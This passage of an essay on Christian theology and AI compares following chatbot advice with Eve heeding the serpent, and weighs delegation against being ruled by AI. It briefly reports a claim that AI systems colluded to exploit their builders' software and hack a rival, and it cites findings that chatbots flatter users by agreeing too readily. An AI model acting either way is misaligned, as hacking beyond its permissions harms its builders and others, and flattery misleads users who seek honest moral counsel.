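The serpent in Genesis seems to know what it is doing, but pastormiles denies that AI has any will, and *Image and Artifact* concludes that a machine can neither sin nor obey. The paper adds that "the machine did it" will be no defence when God judges the people who built or used the machine. If this is right, someone who thinks he is obeying a chatbot is obeying the company behind it.

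Barlow describes an Egyptian temple statue of the god Horus, now owned by a Chicago museum, that fits this objection. The statue is a stone falcon with a shaft running from its tail to its beak. A priest hid in a room below, pulled cords to make the beak and crown nod, and answered worshippers' questions through the shaft, so anyone who followed the statue's answers was obeying the priest.

As Barlow acknowledges, nobody speaks through a chatbot in this way. A company chooses the writing the system learns from and trains it to be helpful, but usually doesn't know what it will tell a particular user. Littlejohn goes further, saying that AI now behaves as if it had a mind of its own. He cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company, in which he says systems worked together to find weaknesses in their own builders' software and hack a rival. So a user who follows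 a chatbot's strange suggestion may not be carrying out anyone's wishes.

Sometimes the company does intend the advice, as when it trains a shopping assistant to favour its own products. AI then closely resembles the serpent of Christian tradition, since Augustine and many others believed that the devil spoke through the animal. But the people who run the company are human, and Genesis 1:28 does not put them above or below their customers, so a customer who falls for the advice has not submitted to a lower creature. The advice has given some people power over others, which is what worried pastormiles.

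People can defer to something that has no will, though, as when they accept the time from a stopped clock. Isaiah's carpenter prays to a block of wood, and he looks more foolish because the wood wants nothing. A user who asks a chatbot for permission to leave the house has treated it as an authority, even if it has no will either. The objection therefore counts against describing AI as a tempter, but it does not excuse the user.

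The comparison can also do harm. In Theopolis Institute's *Perfect Love Casts Out AI Doomerism*, Isaac Willour, who advises investors on dealing with large companies, warns against treating AI's output as inherently good or evil, because this comes close to giving AI an agency that belongs only to creatures and God. Someone who hears in church that a chatbot is like the serpent may come to think of it as cunning, and so credit it with more authority than before.

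### Balaam's donkey and the ant

God condemned Adam and Eve for eating the fruit. If that was their whole offence, it didn't matter that an animal had recommended it. Elsewhere in the Bible, people do well to learn from animals.

The best example is in Numbers 22, where the king of Moab hires the seer Balaam to curse Israel. Balaam's donkey sees an angel blocking the road with a drawn sword, but Balaam does not. She turns into a field, then crushes his foot against a wall, and finally lies down under him. He beats her each time. God then enables her to speak, and she asks whether she has ever behaved this way in all the years he has ridden her. He admits she has not. God opens his eyes, and the angel says he would have killed Balaam if the donkey had not turned away.

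A defender of the inversion reading can say that God gave Balaam's donkey her words, so listening to her meant listening to God. But she had already been right three times before she spoke, using only her own eyes, and the angel reproaches Balaam for beating her each time. When she speaks, she appeals to her record of years without trouble. Given that record, three refusals on one journey should have made Balaam stop and look for a reason, even though he could see nothing wrong.

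Balaam's donkey never asks him to disobey God, and she does not take over the journey. He is still her rider at the end, and the angel tells him to continue. So a subordinate can correct a ruler's mistake without reversing their ranks.

The other two passages support a more modest kind of learning. Job tells his friends to ask the animals, which will teach them (12:7), although he is partly mocking his friends for telling him what every creature knows. Proverbs 6:6 tells a lazy person to study the ant, which stores food in summer without a ruler to make it work. The ant gives no advice, so the person has to watch it and decide what to learn. Job also says that the ear tests words as the palate tastes food (12:11), which is good advice for anyone reading what a chatbot has written.

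These passages refute the claim that taking direction from a lower creature is always wrong. The defender must make a narrower claim, that the fault lay in preferring the serpent's word to God's known command. He can still keep the idea of office if, as The Gospel Coalition holds, the commission is part of people's relationship with God. On that view, a human who sets aside God's command has stopped ruling on God's behalf, so breaking the command and abandoning the office are the same failure.

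That is a good reply, but it makes the adviser's rank irrelevant. Applied to AI, it implies that a user is wrong to follow a chatbot against a duty he knows, but he would be equally wrong to follow another person against that duty. It gives no reason to object to following advice that conflicts with no duty.

### Compasses, blood tests and cockpit warnings

The comparison also seems to imply that many ordinary practices are wrong. If people should not let a lower thing overrule their judgment, then sailors should not steer by a compass, which ranks below any animal, and doctors should not change a patient's diet because of a blood test. A pilot flying through cloud may feel sure that the plane is level when it is turning, so instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. This too would be wrong, even though it helps pilots land safely in fog.

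The difference between an instrument that reports a fact and an AI that recommends an action is not always clear. A compass only reports a fact, but somebody chose the level at which a laboratory marks a blood test result as abnormal, and for many patients the mark amounts to a recommendation. Airliners also carry a warning system that detects an approaching plane and tells the pilot aloud to climb or descend. Pilots are generally supposed to follow it even when an air traffic controller has told them the opposite, and hardly anyone objects to their obeying a machine over a human.

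The arrangement is acceptable because people decided that planes should not collide, tested the system, wrote the rule that gives it priority, and can change that rule. The pilot follows the machine within limits people set. A user could follow AI in the same way, so the objection defeats any version of the comparison that condemns all deference.

However, a chatbot, unlike a compass, can give someone reasons to set aside an obligation. It can explain why a promise no longer binds the person who made it, much as the serpent gave the woman a reason to think that God's command did not protect her. Trusting instruments therefore does little to justify following such advice.

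### When refusing advice is poor stewardship

If God made people responsible for the earth, they should presumably use the best help available. WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ* bases this argument on God's grant of dominion. Willour gives the example of protecting children from grooming in online games. No one person could read all the data in time, a team would cost too much, and the work can do terrible psychological damage to those who do it. He thinks AI can analyze the data while people judge the abuse to be evil and decide how to enforce the law. The blog post *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026) adds that Christians who reject AI by reflex leave it to people with no theology.

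According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, some people in AI companies hold a secular version of the argument. They think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps even wrong, for people to keep control once AI has proved better than humans at curing diseases or averting disasters. For example, they say people should drive much less, or stop, if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

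Jesus's parable of the talents (Matthew 25:14–30) supports the general point. A master leaves money with three servants. Two double their shares by trading, while the third buries his out of fear. The master calls him wicked and lazy, and says he should at least have left the money with the bankers. The servant would have done better to delegate to people who knew more about money than he did.

Refusal can also hurt other people. A driver who ignores a faster route loses ten minutes of his own time. A radiologist who ignores a more accurate system because he wants to stay in charge may cause a patient's death, and patients could fairly object to bearing that risk for the sake of his dignity. Even in the earlier invented example of reliance, a moderately skilled person did better by accepting every answer than by carelessly overriding the system.

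This is the hardest objection for the inversion reading, but it depends on what "better" means. Accident figures can show that self-driving cars kill fewer people, but not whether a town should lower its speed limit, since that depends on how its residents weigh their time against their safety. AI and Faith raises the possibility that AI could manage the garden of Eden more efficiently than humans ever have. It might, but God gave the humans the work as well as the garden, and nothing in Genesis suggests that he mainly wanted efficiency.

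A steward also has to consider whether he can undo an arrangement. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari says his biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. No single decision to use AI would cause this. A bank could have a good reason to automate its loans, and a ministry to automate its forecasts, but together such decisions could leave people unable to judge the systems they depend on. So although it can be irresponsible to refuse AI's help with a particular decision, it can also be irresponsible to accept so much help that refusing is no longer possible.

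### Doing a task and governing people

AI companies argued publicly about this boundary in November 2026. Mills reported on 25 November that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people should have agency over the future.

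Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting it complete tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). He thought that giving AI more freedom in such work was often clearly desirable and would save many lives (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He also accepted that companies might need to slow some uses to protect jobs and limit how far AI builds its own successors without supervision.

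Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed. Castro observes that the executives' positions may be closer than they sound. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society a terrible idea.

Amodei's distinction is useful because it roughly separates delegation from being ruled. Someone who hands over a task has already chosen its aim. A government chooses aims for other people, most of whom cannot opt out. But some tasks involve governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks, two of which illustrate this problem. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects as professors do now, and would be "ordering humans" around. Research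 is a task, but an AI that runs a laboratory also governs the people who work there. In an essay from the same year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think they should reward in humans. That would amount to governing, even if the systems based their decisions on human values, as he suggested they might. However, Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse, which fits his reply well.

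In Genesis, Joseph's work is a delegated task to Pharaoh but government to the Egyptian farmers. Pharaoh gives Joseph authority over Egypt and keeps only the throne (41:40–44). This works very well for Pharaoh, because Joseph stores enough grain to survive a seven-year famine. But the Egyptians have to buy the grain back, and when their money runs out, they trade their livestock, then their land and their freedom (47:13–25). Similarly, a company that delegates hiring to AI may be in full control of it while the applicants have no say.

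Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from Genesis that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This is a fair reading, since Genesis gives no other creature this office. But people who hold an office can employ others to help them, so the verse rules out a robot that governs in its own right more clearly than one that carries out a human decision.

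### Four cases

After these objections, the comparison is much narrower than the one Calvin or Kline would have drawn. It applies when a person lets a system's advice override a duty he already knows about, as Eve did with the serpent's advice. The idea of delegation, rather than Genesis 3, supplies the questions needed to judge whether he has also lost control of what he delegated: who sets the aim, who can check the result and who can refuse.

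| | Who sets the aim | Who can check the result | Who can refuse | Is a known duty overridden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-reading system | Hospital and patient | Doctors, with biopsies and later scans | Doctor, and sometimes the patient | Only if the doctor ignores what he sees |
| Navigation app | Driver chooses where to go; company decides what counts as a good route | Driver, roughly | Driver | Rarely |
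| Video feed | Mostly the company | Company; users see only what it selects | User, by closing it | Sometimes, through lost time |
| Chatbot asked for moral guidance | User, within the company's training | Nobody can test it directly; the user can examine the reasons | User | Often, because the duty is the subject |

A hospital that uses software to look for tumours has a clear aim that its patients share, but the software's mistakes can be hard to find. Doctors discover a false alarm when they take a tissue sample, but they don't usually take one after an all-clear, so a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. The hospital can look for missed tumours by having doctors reread some of the scans that the software cleared. The patient has less control, since she can refuse treatment but may never learn that software read her scan.

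If the software marks a spot where the radiologist sees nothing, he is in Balaam's position and should look again. But suppose he sees a lump that the software does not mark, and he signs the report because he is behind schedule. He has let the system override his duty to the patient. That does resemble Eve's mistake, although deferring to a senior colleague would have been equally wrong.

The navigation app is the least worrying case. The driver decides where to go, can ignore any instruction, and soon notices if he is in the wrong town. He doesn't find out whether another road would have been quicker, but little depends on it. The app could conflict with a duty if it sent him past a no-entry sign or down a flooded road, and he would have to weigh a visible prohibition against the app's confident directions. People who live on a quiet street that the app has filled with traffic have a better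 complaint than the driver, because they didn't choose the aim and cannot refuse the result.

The serpent is a poor comparison for the video feed, since the feed may never advise the user to do anything. If he promised to read to his daughter and is still watching at her bedtime, he has neglected a duty without anyone persuading him to. The feed still does badly on the questions about delegation. The company wants people to keep watching, while the user may only have wanted to see one clip. He can judge each video and close the feed, but he cannot judge the selection and usually cannot change how the feed works.

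Asking a chatbot for moral advice comes closest to what happened in Eden. A man who promised his dying father that he would look after his brother might ask a chatbot whether he may stop. He chose the question and can ignore the answer, but he has no equivalent of a biopsy or road sign to check it against. He may also want permission, and Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots can be too ready to agree. If the chatbot gives him a good argument for breaking the promise, and he breaks it for that reason, he has done much the same as Eve. Another reason for caution, from an article by The Gospel Coalition, is that AI learns from human writing and can amplify the moral confusion in it.

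The chatbot could also remind him of the promise when he had half forgotten it, and he would then be wrong to ignore the reminder just because it came from a machine. *Image and Artifact* denies that a machine can make people wise, because a machine does not fear the Lord. This seems too strong. Nobody knows whether ants fear the Lord, yet Proverbs says a lazy person can become wise by studying them.

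It matters more whether the man knows his duty from a source other than the chatbot. Eve could compare the serpent's claims with a command she had not learned from the serpent. Willour considers help with studying scripture a good use of AI, and for finding passages it probably is. But a user who relies on a chatbot to tell him what God commands, and then asks it whether the command applies to him, cannot check its answers as Eve could unless he opens a Bible or asks someone who knows it.
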